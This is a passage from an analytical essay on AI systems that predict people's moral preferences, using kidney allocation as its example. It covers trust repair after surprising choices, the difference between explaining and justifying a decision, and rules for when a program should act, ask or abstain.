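Some advocates of these predictors would benefit if the predictors succeeded. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote both of Earp's papers and, with Rehren, the study of reversed dilemma answers, declares that he founded and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc. Julian Savulescu, who also co-wrote both of Earp's papers, declares that he is a consultant to Bayer's bioethics committee and sits on an advisory panel of the Hevolution Foundation. Wendler, who helped to invent the predictor, also co-wrote the review that put surrogates' accuracy at 68%, though other studies found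 similar figures. The Swiss results are useful partly because two of the researchers, Starke and Jox, had publicly criticised the personalised predictor before they helped to build a prototype.

### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

Tom and a pooled model make similar errors when they predict Maria's moral preferences. Both start from other people's weights and move towards hers as evidence comes in, so both are least accurate when she is unusual and there is little evidence about her. Both can also wrongly treat a choice she made when she was tired as evidence of what she values.

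The rule's errors are distributed differently from those of surrogates. In a survey that Shalowitz and colleagues used for their rule, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Applied to 1,000 such patients, the rule would be wrong about all 250 who wanted to be kept alive. If surrogates were also right 75% of the time, whatever the patient wanted, they would make 250 errors too, but only about 62 would involve patients who wanted to be kept alive. A single program used in many hospitals would repeat the rule's pattern of errors in all of them, but its developers could test it on thousands of cases and correct it everywhere at once, which can't be done with individual surrogates.

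People also share a background that helps them predict one another. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle explains that people assume others have beliefs and desires, infer these quickly, and know their community's norms, including when it is acceptable to break one. Human behavior would be far less predictable to a robot without this background. Language models have since narrowed the gap by learning a great deal about norms from text, but Delphi's verdict on $15 million worth of Christmas presents shows the kind of mistake hardly any relative would make. A shared background can also mislead relatives when they assume a patient's view is the same as their own.

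The difference in accountability is harder to remove through better engineering. Doctors can ask Maria's husband why he thinks she would refuse treatment, and he can admit that he is thinking of what he could bear himself. He will also have to live with the decision. A program can produce reasons on request, but people can hold only the hospital that used it or the company that built it responsible for them.

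In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a patient preference predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. Some worried that hospitals would use the predictions to deny expensive care. The other five surrogates would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen, so a more accurate prediction would not have helped them.

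Earp and colleagues likewise want families and doctors to remain responsible and to treat the prediction as one more piece of evidence. Their critics doubt that this arrangement would last. A husband who believes his wife would have wanted to live may find it hard to maintain that view despite a numerical prediction that she wouldn't have, and may feel that he now has to prove his case. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to defend their views when doctors disagree, and that families could decline to see the prediction.

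## What repairs trust after a surprising choice?

People usually clear up misunderstandings with one another within seconds. Suppose Maria's husband tells a doctor that she would want the kidney to go to "the one with the children". Both patients have dependants, so the doctor asks, "The one with four?" The husband says yes, he means patient B, and the doctor nods. The doctor has noticed a problem, signalled it, got a clarification and confirmed it, and neither trusts the other any less.

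### How people repair a conversation

Researchers who study conversation call such a correction a repair. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* divides a repair into a trouble source, an initiation and a completion. Here the trouble source is "the one with the children", the doctor's question is the initiation, and the husband's answer is the completion. The nod then shows him that his answer was enough.

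Listeners can be more or less precise when they signal that they haven't understood. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity* lists five common ways to signal this in English. A listener can say "huh?", ask "who?" or "when?", repeat part of the sentence with a question word, repeat part of it alone, or offer an interpretation for the speaker to accept or reject. "Huh?" leaves the speaker to guess what went wrong, whereas an interpretation such as "The one with four?" needs only a yes or a no.

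Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, compared conversations in 12 languages from eight language families. They found that people across the sample frequently used the same basic system, in which listeners signal trouble and speakers fix what they said. Even the word "huh?" sounds much alike across language groups, according to *Repair*. The system is less dependable online, and people on Reddit often start a repair that nobody completes.

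In conversation, people can repair a misunderstanding by asking what the other person meant. A family surprised by a hospital program's choice may not have that option, because the program may not take questions and the surgeon may already have transplanted the kidney. Asking for clarification also assumes that the trouble is a misunderstanding. Patient A's daughter may understand that the program put patient B first and think it was wrong. Clarifying the choice won't win back her trust, so the hospital has to say something else.

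### Apologies, denials and silence

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compared apologies and denials as ways to repair trust. According to a Washington University summary with the same title, an apology worked better after a failure of competence, but a denial worked better after a failure of integrity. *I Don't Believe You* (2019) describes one of the cases, in which a tax accountant was accused of deliberately filing an improper return. People trusted him more if he denied it and blamed office politics than if he apologised.

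Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, explain the difference by what each reply conveys. An apology admits guilt but signals that the person will do better, while a denial contests the guilt but signals no improvement. Silence neither contests the guilt nor signals improvement. Their two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, supported their prediction that silence is a poor response to both kinds of failure.

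In an invented example, Maria thinks there is a 50% chance that an accusation against her accountant is true. She would rate her trust in an innocent accountant at 90 out of 100.

- If the accusation is carelessness, she would trust a careless accountant 75 if he apologised and 40 if he denied it. An apology leaves her trust at 75. After a denial she still doesn't know whether he did it, so her trust averages 90 and 40, which is 65.
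- If the accusation is fraud, she would trust a fraudster 25 if he apologised and 10 if he denied it. An apology now leaves her trust at 25, and a denial leaves it at 50.

Denial repairs trust better in the second case only because admitting to fraud is so damaging. It does so whether or not the accountant is guilty, so these results are a poor guide to what a hospital ought to say. A hospital that knows its program favoured rich patients would be lying if it denied this, and the program's records could reveal the lie.

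Experiments on organisations have produced conflicting results about which reply works. In *Denial outperforms apology*, Fuoli and colleagues report that denial worked better than apology. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* reports an experiment with 368 people in which an apology for an ethical failure restored more trust than an excuse or a refusal to accept responsibility, because people found the apology more credible. The paper still describes the apology as a "double-edged sword".

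Esterwood and Robert (2022) list four usual ways for robots to repair trust: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. They also note that research on robots had not explicitly examined failures of benevolence, such as a robot acting in direct conflict with a person's desires. Patient A's family may see a surprising kidney choice as this kind of failure.

Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, compared a robot's apology, denial and compensation in a laboratory. Denial made people more uncomfortable than the other two, whether the robot had failed in competence or in integrity. Discomfort is not the same as distrust, so this result doesn't refute the finding about accountants, but it gives designers another reason not to build a program that denies its mistakes.

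### When the same failure happens again

*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) describes the evidence on apologies, denials and promises by robots as mixed, and suggests that the results may depend on what kind of mind people think a robot has. Some repairs may work better on people who believe a robot can feel emotion, and others on people who believe it has intentions. Someone who sees the kidney program as a formula has little reason to care about an apology from it.

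She may still care whether the hospital has fixed it, and a second failure is evidence that it hasn't. Suppose the program wrongly passes over a patient who has waited a long time, the hospital apologises, and Maria thinks there is an 80% chance that the hospital has corrected the fault. She believes that a corrected program would make this mistake in 2% of similar cases and an uncorrected one in 20%. If the next similar case goes wrong too, the chance that the hospital corrected the fault falls to

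$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 29\%$$

After one more failure it is about 4%. Repeating the same apology can't do much about this, but evidence that the program has changed could. For instance, the hospital could rerun the old cases and show that the program now chooses differently.

Learned models are especially prone to repeating an error after an apology, because a wrong weight affects many later choices. If the program apologizes automatically but nobody changes the weight, the apology implies that the error won't recur, yet it will in the next similar case.

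### An explanation and a justification for the same kidney

An apology is also the wrong reply if the hospital stands by the choice. Suppose the program gave the kidney to patient B and did what its designers intended. Patient A, who had waited nine years to B's seven, is still waiting. When A's daughter asks why, the hospital could give her an explanation:

> The program compared the two patients on eight features. Patient B has four dependants and would gain more years of life. Together these counted for more than patient A's longer wait.

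Or it could give her a justification:

> Patient A had waited longer, and we normally put the longest wait first. We made an exception because four children depend on patient B and B would gain more years of life. We believe these reasons can outweigh two years of waiting.

Both replies give the same features, but the justification also includes an admission that the choice went against one norm, and it lists the values the choice served. A's daughter can dispute that, for example by saying that her father's two dependants matter too. If the real cause was a clerk who typed 70 years instead of seven, neither reply would be adequate, and the hospital would owe her an apology and a correction.

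The main evidence that the difference between justifying a choice and explaining it matters comes from *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (Phillips and Malle, 2025). The paper studied robots that could follow one norm only by breaking another, so some observers were bound to disapprove. In three experiments with 3,596 people, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even among people who directly disagreed with what the robot had done.

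Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the particular act while also seeing it as generally competent to make trustworthy decisions. If the same is true of the kidney program, A's daughter could still think that her father should have had the kidney, yet accept that the hospital was weighing the right things. Gaining that acceptance would be a more realistic goal for a hospital than persuading her that it chose correctly.

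Delphi is a research system that gives short verdicts on everyday situations. People who asked it moral questions, through either a humanlike robot or a web page, rated its moral competence highly and found it trustworthy. But they faulted it for not justifying its verdicts, and they hesitated to rely on such systems in future. The missing justifications may not have caused this hesitation, since people could have other reasons for not wanting moral advice from a machine.

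In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants who got advice from a robot often questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Even participants who agreed with the advice often gave the robot no credit and followed it for a reason they already had, such as that fewer people would die. A good justification might therefore convince people that a choice was right without making them trust the machine that made it.

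*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* provides the strongest contrary evidence. In its experiments, a robot explained morally ambiguous behaviour by appealing to its own interests, to other people's interests, or to what was good, logical or normal. When people watched the robot on video, the type of appeal did not significantly affect how moral or trustworthy they thought it was. When the robot was in the room, the type of appeal had only scattered effects. For instance, people held the robot less responsible for behaviour that affected someone's freedom if it appealed to what was normal.

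An appeal to what is good sounds like a justification, so this result is hard to reconcile with the other experiments. A robot may regain less trust by claiming to do good than by admitting which norm it broke and saying what it gained. That would fit both results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

A justification also has to appeal to a value that people accept. In the explosion experiment by Kox and colleagues, the partner said it had chosen its route to save time, but students then thought it cared about them even less. PsyPost's *Robots that lie* describes similar limits. People were most approving of a robot that lied to a patient, because the lie spared the patient pain. They were least approving of a cleaning robot with a hidden camera, although some suggested it might be filming for security.

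### A reason that suits the speaker

An explanation that would be convincing from a person can be absurd from a machine. In the earlier experiments on phantom costs, a robot offered people $2 to eat a cookie and said that the cookies were left over from a meal with its friends. People suspected hidden risks or bad intentions. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) thought the robot's unlikely story might have caused some of this suspicion.

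They repeated the experiment online and analysed the answers of 292 Americans. Each participant saw either a human or the robot Nao offering a cookie, with or without the $2. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the story about friends 5.5 for plausibility when the human told it and 2.8 when the robot did. Participants who found the story more plausible suspected fewer bad intentions, trusted the agent more and were more likely to eat the cookie.

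The size of plausibility's effect on eating the cookie is uncertain. Lebrun and colleagues report that each extra point of plausibility made people 7.7 times more likely to accept. This figure multiplies the odds of accepting, not the probability, and it seems to apply to the human. Combining it with their estimate of the difference between the two agents gives a multiplier of only about 1.5 for the robot.

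The experiment also can't show that implausible stories cause suspicion. Participants all heard the same story and rated its plausibility only after deciding about the cookie and judging the agent's intentions. Someone who already distrusted the robot may have rated the story lower for that reason. Lebrun and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary plausibility and recommend doing so in a future experiment.

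Their practical advice is still sensible. An explanation has to account adequately for the offer and be believable coming from whoever gives it. If the kidney program reported that it had felt sorry for patient B's children, few people would believe it, and they might wonder what the hospital was hiding. "The program gives extra weight to dependants" is less touching but believable.

### A tone that suits the case

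Zhang and Zhao studied the role of a chatbot's tone in an experiment that Dolan (2026) describes in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. In the experiment, 447 people in China chatted with a chatbot about personal stress for about six minutes. One version was warm and used emojis, and another was formal and efficient. Participants then read a moral dilemma, which was life-or-death for some and less serious for others. The chatbot either accepted harm to one person for a greater good or refused to cause any harm.

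People's judgments of the chatbot's moral capacities depended on the combination of tone and dilemma, while tone alone made little difference. In the less serious dilemmas, people found the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. When lives were at stake, they attributed more moral agency and moral emotion to the formal one, especially if it recommended the trade-off.

This suggests that a hospital should not use a cheerful chatbot to tell A's daughter about the kidney. The evidence is indirect, because Zhang and Zhao studied advice on a dilemma rather than replies to someone whom a choice had hurt. They also divided participants among eight combinations of two tones, two levels of seriousness and two recommendations, which leaves about 56 people in each if the groups were equal. Zhang would rather help people "trust AI more wisely" than get them to trust it more,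 and doesn't think developers should simply make AI systems more empathic.

### Trust that the system has not earned

The main objection to all these methods is that they can increase trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Perfection Not Required?*, summarise two older examples of this. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people distrusted an automated system more after seeing it make errors, unless they learned why it might make them. But the explanation also increased their trust and reliance when these weren't warranted. Ehrlich and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a poor recommendation if it came with a good reason.

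Neither finding concerned moral choices, where the danger is probably greater. Nobody can show A's daughter a correct answer, so if a well-written justification misleads her, nothing is likely to correct the impression. Phillips and Malle's experiments measured how trustworthy robots seemed, and a good justification could make a robot seem more trustworthy without improving its next choice.

An explanation can also misdescribe the model it is supposed to explain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make this objection in *Justifiability and AI* to two popular methods for explaining a "black box", a model too complex for people to follow. After the fact, both methods build a simpler model that gives the same result for one particular person.

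The first, LIME, fits a straight-line model to a single case. If a bank's program refuses Steve a loan, LIME looks for a weighted sum that gives the same result and reports the weights as the explanation. The weights for another applicant, Stacey, could be very different, because a straight line can follow a curve closely at one point but not everywhere.

In an invented kidney example, a program gives a patient with n dependants 2√n points. If families were told the slope of the best straight line near their relative's case, the family of a patient with one dependant would hear that each dependant is worth one point, and the family of a patient with four would hear half a point. Each figure is roughly right for small changes to that patient's case, but neither is the program's rule.

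SHAP, the other method, divides the credit for a prediction among the features. It borrows an idea from game theory, which Babic and colleagues illustrate with a shared taxi. If Alice orders the taxi, it costs her $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob orders it, it costs him $15, and adding Alice costs another $5. Averaging over both orders gives $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob. SHAP similarly averages each feature's contribution. This is one reasonable way to divide up the prediction, but it doesn't describe the steps the model took to reach that prediction.

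Babic and colleagues call such explanations rationalisations. That is a little harsh, because a line that fits well near Steve's case does predict how a slightly higher income would change his result. But a bank that presents the line as the reason for its decision claims more than it knows. Babic and colleagues add that people who later discover an explanation was unfaithful become even more disillusioned with the system.

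A language model could make matters worse, because it could write an equally persuasive justification for giving the kidney to either patient, citing children for patient B or waiting time for patient A. Neither justification would need to reflect how the program chose.

### Can people justify a choice that they can't explain?

Babic and colleagues reply that people have been looking for the wrong thing. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood to find out whether he has a disease, because the service will test it and donating is less trouble than seeing his doctor. This motivating reason explains what he did, but on balance he has no good normative reason to donate, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

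Babic and colleagues claim that people can trust a model without understanding it if it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable. On their view, explaining a black box means finding its motivating reasons, which nobody can reliably do, whereas justifying its decision needs only normative reasons, which people can supply by moral argument. They compare trusting such a model to trusting paracetamol, which doctors have used for decades without fully knowing how it works, because trials support its use and regulators have approved it. Similarly, an appeal court normally reviews the reasons in a judge's ruling, not the judge's hidden motives.

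This use of "justification" differs from Phillips and Malle's. In their experiments, a justification includes both why the robot acted and which norm the act upheld. For Babic and colleagues, a justification can be sound even if it played no part in producing the choice. They also think people should write justifications and machines, at least for now, should not. The evidence that a robot's own justification restores trust therefore doesn't show that one written afterwards by a hospital would do the same.

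Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, open algorithm that allocates organs fairly, except that a patient who drives a red sports car has a slightly lower chance of fair treatment. They use the example to show that understanding an algorithm doesn't always create trust, but it also reveals a difficulty with giving people only a justification for each result. People distrust this algorithm because they understand it, and from justifications alone they might never learn about the cars. Whenever a driver who was passed over had also waited slightly less time than the recipient, the hospital could truthfully cite the difference in waiting time.

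In Babic and colleagues' example of a racially divided transplant queue, 50 older White patients in poor health take the first 50 places, and 50 younger, healthier Black patients take the rest. This looks unjustifiable even without inspecting the model. Babic and colleagues consider the defence that the hospital drew the order at random. But a random draw would put all the White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so the defence is almost certainly false. It is also an explanation, because it makes a claim about how the queue came about.

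In another example, a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, and Black patients turn out to be four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The policy is still justified if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's tests miss illness in Black patients. The hospital can't tell whether its policy is justified until it finds out why the policy had this result.

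Babic and colleagues are therefore right that people can justify a decision without knowing every step that led to it, but people still need to know some of the causes. Babic and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that a justification can depend on the process as well as the outcome, and that an appeal court would take notice if a judge had accepted a bribe.

A hospital can check some causes without examining the model's inner workings. If it tells A's daughter that patient B came first because B has four children, it can run the case again with no children. If the program still chooses B, the children weren't the deciding factor, and the hospital should withdraw its justification. If the model uses eight features, the hospital could test each one in a few minutes. A language model that reads a patient's whole file is much harder to test, because it might respond to a detail that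 nobody thinks to change.

Many kidney programs may not have to choose between explaining and justifying. A weighted sum of eight features is simple enough for people to read, and Babic and colleagues prefer simple models for critical decisions when they perform well enough. The hospital can explain a choice by giving the actual weights and justify it by defending them.

Matching a model's weights to what people said in a survey isn't enough to justify its choice. Babic and colleagues reject settling moral questions by majority, and point out that slavery was wrong however many people supported it. "Most people would have chosen patient B" explains where a pooled model's choice came from, but patient A's daughter can reasonably ask why most people's opinion should decide. A prediction of one person's wishes is a better justification if the decision belongs to that person. "She would have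 refused the ventilator" is a good reason to withhold it from Maria, but her opinion about which of two strangers should get a kidney gives her no authority to decide.

Babic and colleagues admit that an institution could use justifications merely to placate people. They still want institutions to justify sensitive decisions about scarce resources, partly because others can challenge a stated reason. If the hospital tells A's daughter that it puts dependent children ahead of two years' waiting, she can ask whether it did so for the last ten patients. If it didn't, she has grounds for appeal that the program's score alone would not have given her.

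## When should a system act on its prediction, ask, or decline to choose?

A hospital has less to justify after a choice if it asks the right person beforehand. Suppose Maria sits on a committee that decides which patient gets a kidney, and a program votes for her when she is away. It can vote the way it predicts she would, or it can abstain and instead ask, defer to a person or report that it is undecided.

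### A simple rule for asking

The rule derived here is an illustration, not an established standard. Let p be the chance that the program's prediction matches Maria's considered view, and let s be the chance that her answer would match it if she were asked now. Her answer may differ from her considered view because people change some of their answers to close cases. Let r be the burden of asking her divided by the harm of a wrong vote.

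If a wrong vote costs 1, acting on the prediction costs 1 − p on average. Asking costs r, plus 1 − s for the times when her answer misses. Asking is therefore better when

$$r + (1 - s) < 1 - p, \quad\text{or}\quad p < s - r$$

With r = 0.05, a wrong vote is as bad as twenty questions. If Maria is perfectly consistent, the program should ask whenever p is below 0.95. If s = 0.9, it should ask only when p is below 0.85.

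| Chance that her answer is right (s) | Threshold, r = 0.01 | Threshold, r = 0.05 | Threshold, r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer would raise s from 90% to 97%, but at r = 0.05 the burden of the two extra questions would outweigh that gain. At r = 0.01 they would be worth asking, provided Maria didn't just repeat her first answer from memory.

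Similar rules appear in research on AI agents. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that defer to an expert when their own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the penalty for asking. The robot in *PACT* (2026) compares its estimated need to ask with the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for an error, which amounts to assuming that s = 1.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, allow for people who don't know the answer. Their simulated robot has failed at a task and can either try a repair or ask what went wrong. A wrong repair adds a penalty of 10 units, and a question adds 3. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives no useful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. Under these conditions, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance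 of being right. If the penalty for a question rises to 6 units, the threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that p is well calibrated, so that about 85% of the votes the program rates at 85% match Maria's view. A model's stated confidence may be useless as an estimate of p. When Pathak and Krishna tested six small, open models that process images and text, one gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 on every failed grasp. Another always gave 100, even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. Three of the six always or almost always asked a question, whatever the drawbacks of asking. Larger models may do better, but the advice to rely on measured accuracy applies to Maria's program too. Its developers can hold back some of her answers and count how often the program predicts them correctly.

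However, the 65% that a Bradley-Terry model gives for patient A is the chance that Maria would pick A on a given occasion, not p. If she leans towards A and that is her considered view, the program could assign a probability close to 100% that A is the right vote.

The value of s also depends on whether the program interprets her reply correctly. In the robot study, asking a question raised four models' accuracy to between 70% and 81% when the simulated person answered in the same words as the list of possible causes. When the replies sounded more like ordinary speech, accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another, while the other two still performed adequately.

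The burden of asking and the harm of a wrong choice also have to be known, and they may fall on different people. Answering the question takes Maria's time, but a wrong vote harms a patient, so she shouldn't set r alone. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI's instructions for its assistants, which leave the model to weigh the time a user wastes on trivial questions against the risk that a wrong assumption leads to actions that are hard to reverse. *LHAW* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more of its tasks when its instructions described the user as an available supervisor, but gained more from each question when they described the user as very busy.

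Finally, the rule assumes that there is time to ask and that the choice is final. If Maria can easily correct a choice afterwards, as she cannot with a transplant, asking first may not be worthwhile. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that simulates possible answers to a question and estimates how much they would improve its next action. On household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences, against 44% for an assistant trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate test where users could correct its answers, it often estimated that asking first would have no benefit.

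### People who would rather flip a coin

Maria may not want to choose at all. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups the same 15 pairs of kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient from each pair, while the 62 in the other could also choose to flip a coin.

| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
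| Had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

Many people who chose to flip a coin probably had a leaning that they preferred not to act on. If they had no leaning, splitting the 275 coin-flip answers evenly should reproduce the forced choices, but it gives the more popular patient 77% of the votes instead of 83%. Leaving the coin flips out gives 89%, which is too high. The groups would match if people who wanted a coin flip picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose. McElfresh and colleagues report both differences as significant, but their test seems to treat each person's 15 answers as independent, which would overstate the certainty.

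They also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when they could. A model fitted to the forced choices would predict such choices very accurately, but it would always deny the heavier drinker the kidney because of a difference that most people didn't want to decide the matter.

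People flip a coin for various reasons. In a second survey, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to each of the 106 people who had flipped at least once. The best model for 29 of them was one in which people flip when the patients seem about equally deserving. For 22, it was one in which people flip when both patients have a strong claim. For another 30, it was a neural network, which doesn't identify a reason for flipping. Each model had only 20 answers to learn from, so these classifications are rough.

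If Maria declines to choose, a program that votes on her behalf should act according to her reason. If she thinks a lottery is the fair way to choose, the program should vote for a lottery. If she just doesn't want to be responsible for the decision, it should leave the choice to the rest of the committee.

### How language models handle the same choices

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on pairs of patients from earlier human studies. The models mostly agreed with people when one patient was clearly favoured, but often disagreed when different features favoured different patients. People put a patient's age above drinking habits, while many of the models did the reverse. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose a rare drinker over a frequent one, whatever the patients' age or health. Both DeepSeek models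 always chose the younger patient. In pairs where people had been divided, the models gave relatively more weight to years of life gained and less to time on the waiting list.

Some of these preferences depended on the order in which the patients were described. When the researchers described patient B first, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in 36% of the pairs, GPT-4o's in 7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none.

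The models also gave much more uniform answers than people did. About 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of model answers, depending on the model. Asking one model many times is therefore a poor way to represent a population. The gap doesn't show that the models are more rigid than any one person, because it compares a crowd with one model answering repeatedly, and a single person also repeats most of her answers.

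When the researchers let models express indecision by flipping a coin instead of choosing which patient should get a kidney, the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip most often, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

The researchers then fine-tuned four open models, meaning they trained them further, on 30 choices from each of 132 people. They tested the models on each person's other ten choices:

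| Accuracy on new choices | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Best small conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People had to choose | 54–58% | 69–77% | 78% |
| People could flip a coin | 41–46% | 56–66% | 67% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, although the best language model only roughly matched a small conventional model trained on the same choices. It also made the models flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were on pairs where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the pairs where the person had flipped. Some of these errors may come from pooling different people's choices, since the prompts described the patients but apparently not the person choosing. Without information about that person, a model can't tell which pairs they would find close.

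These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones aren't necessarily more hesitant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that larger, more recent models, including GPT-5.1, were more decisive than early ones. It suggests that training on human preferences may penalise non-committal answers. In *ABHBench* (2026), models were more stable on moral choices than on other choices, and most were also more certain. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models questions that the stated preferences didn't settle. The models filled the gaps with assumptions such as alphabetical order instead of abstaining. Giving them an explicit option to express uncertainty solved the problem in only some settings.

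*Act or Escalate?* (2026) found the opposite for Moral Machine dilemmas: models that could escalate a case did so 68–100% of the time. Escalating a case is different from flipping a coin, and a dilemma about who dies may seem more suitable for escalation. But escalating most cases doesn't show that a model can recognise a hard one, and a program that sent Maria every vote would be no use to her.

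### Unsure about Maria, or sure that she is torn

A program's estimate that someone will prefer one option can be 50% for two different reasons. The program may have too little data about her, which is statistical uncertainty. Or she may not know which choice is right, which is moral uncertainty, and the estimate can then be 50% even if the program has plenty of data about her.

Let q be the chance that a person picks patient A on a given occasion, and let q̄ be the program's average estimate of it. The uncertainty about her next answer has two parts:

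$$\bar q(1-\bar q) = E[q(1-q)] + \operatorname{Var}(q)$$

The first term on the right is how much she wavers, and the second is how little the program knows about her.

Suppose a new committee member is equally likely to have q = 0.9 or q = 0.1. The program's estimate is 50%, and the two terms are 0.09 and 0.16. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing her q. If she picks A once, the estimate for her next answer rises to 82%. Now suppose hundreds of answers have shown that Maria has q = 0.5 for this pair. The two terms are then 0.25 and 0, and another answer would leave the estimate at 50%.

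Under the threshold rule with r = 0.05, the program should ask the new member, because p = 0.5 is well below 0.85. Asking Maria isn't worthwhile, because her answer would be no better than a coin toss. Voting on the prediction would be just as arbitrary, so the program should report that she is undecided.

A pooled model can also give 50% because half the committee firmly prefers patient A and the other half firmly prefers B. Each reason for the estimate calls for a different output:

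| Why the estimate is 50% | What the program should do |
|---|---|
| It knows too little about a new member | Ask her |
| Maria is torn | Report that she is undecided, list what she sees in favour of each patient, and leave the choice to the committee |
| The members firmly disagree | Report the split and let them settle it by a procedure they have agreed on |

People can be morally unsure about a choice that a model predicts confidently. Maria might pick the lighter drinker every time and still doubt that one drink a week should matter. Choices between two patients can't reveal that doubt, so a survey should let people say that they can't decide, and ask why. Their indecision may also be temporary. Showing Maria a similar case alongside this one could help her form a view, since people become more consistent when they reconsider their answers this way.

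### Showing the prediction before it counts

The program could send Maria its planned vote an hour before the committee counts it. Approving a vote takes less effort than judging the case from scratch, and the delay gives her time to correct a vote that would otherwise be final.

However, seeing the prediction may influence her. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), writers sometimes revise their own work to fit a machine's suggestions. Boerstler's participants rarely changed an answer when asked to confirm it, but they were confirming their own answers, not a program's.

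Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program is right 80% of the time, and Maria rejects 5% of its correct votes and accepts 30% of its wrong ones. The final vote is then wrong in 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% of cases. Asking her afresh with s = 0.9 would give the same error rate but take her more work. If she accepts 60% of the wrong votes, the error rate rises to 16%.

When Maria accepts a wrong prediction, the mistake does further harm if developers treat it as evidence of what she wants. In the 60% case, they would record 12 of every 100 votes as her own view although she would have chosen differently without the prediction. Refitting the model to that record would train it on its own mistakes. Developers can reduce this risk by sometimes asking Maria to choose before they show her the prediction, though she would then have to answer a few more full questions.

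### Correcting the reasons as well as the choice

The program learns about only one case when Maria changes a vote, but it can fix many at once if she can also correct the reasons. For example, she might say that criminal convictions should play no part, and the program could set their weight to zero.

Showing reasons also helps to distinguish wrong weights from wrong facts. If a clerk enters patient B's waiting time as 70 years instead of seven, Maria will reject the vote for patient B. A program that receives only her rejection may lower its estimate of how much she cares about waiting time. If it shows her that it relied on a 70-year wait, she can correct the number without changing the weight.

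People can correct a program by editing the reasons it displays only if those are the reasons it used. Editing a weight in a simple sum changes the next vote, but if an explanation was added afterwards to a black box, editing it may not change the model at all. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, treat interpretability as a debugging tool for people involved in a moral decision. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how well people would make such corrections.

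People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Some of Keswani's participants said that more features were important than their choices reflected. The program should therefore show Maria what a correction would do. In the first section's example, the program gives a 65% chance that she picks patient A. If she says that a dependant should count as much as a year, the two sides balance and the estimate falls to 50%. She may decide that this is right or that she overstated the change. Correcting the program this way takes more effort than answering yes or no, because she has to think about rules as well as cases.

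### Refitting without chasing noise

When Maria's answers change, her old weights may no longer represent her. Refitting is most useful for people with the least stable answers, whose models went out of date fastest in Keswani's study, but their new answers are also the hardest to interpret.

A program that refits after every surprising answer will fit noise. If Maria gives her usual answer to a case 90% of the time, a single departure means little, but three in a row would happen by chance only 0.1% of the time. If she gives her usual answer only 60% of the time, three departures in a row would happen by chance 6% of the time, so the program should ask whether she has changed her mind before it discards her old answers.

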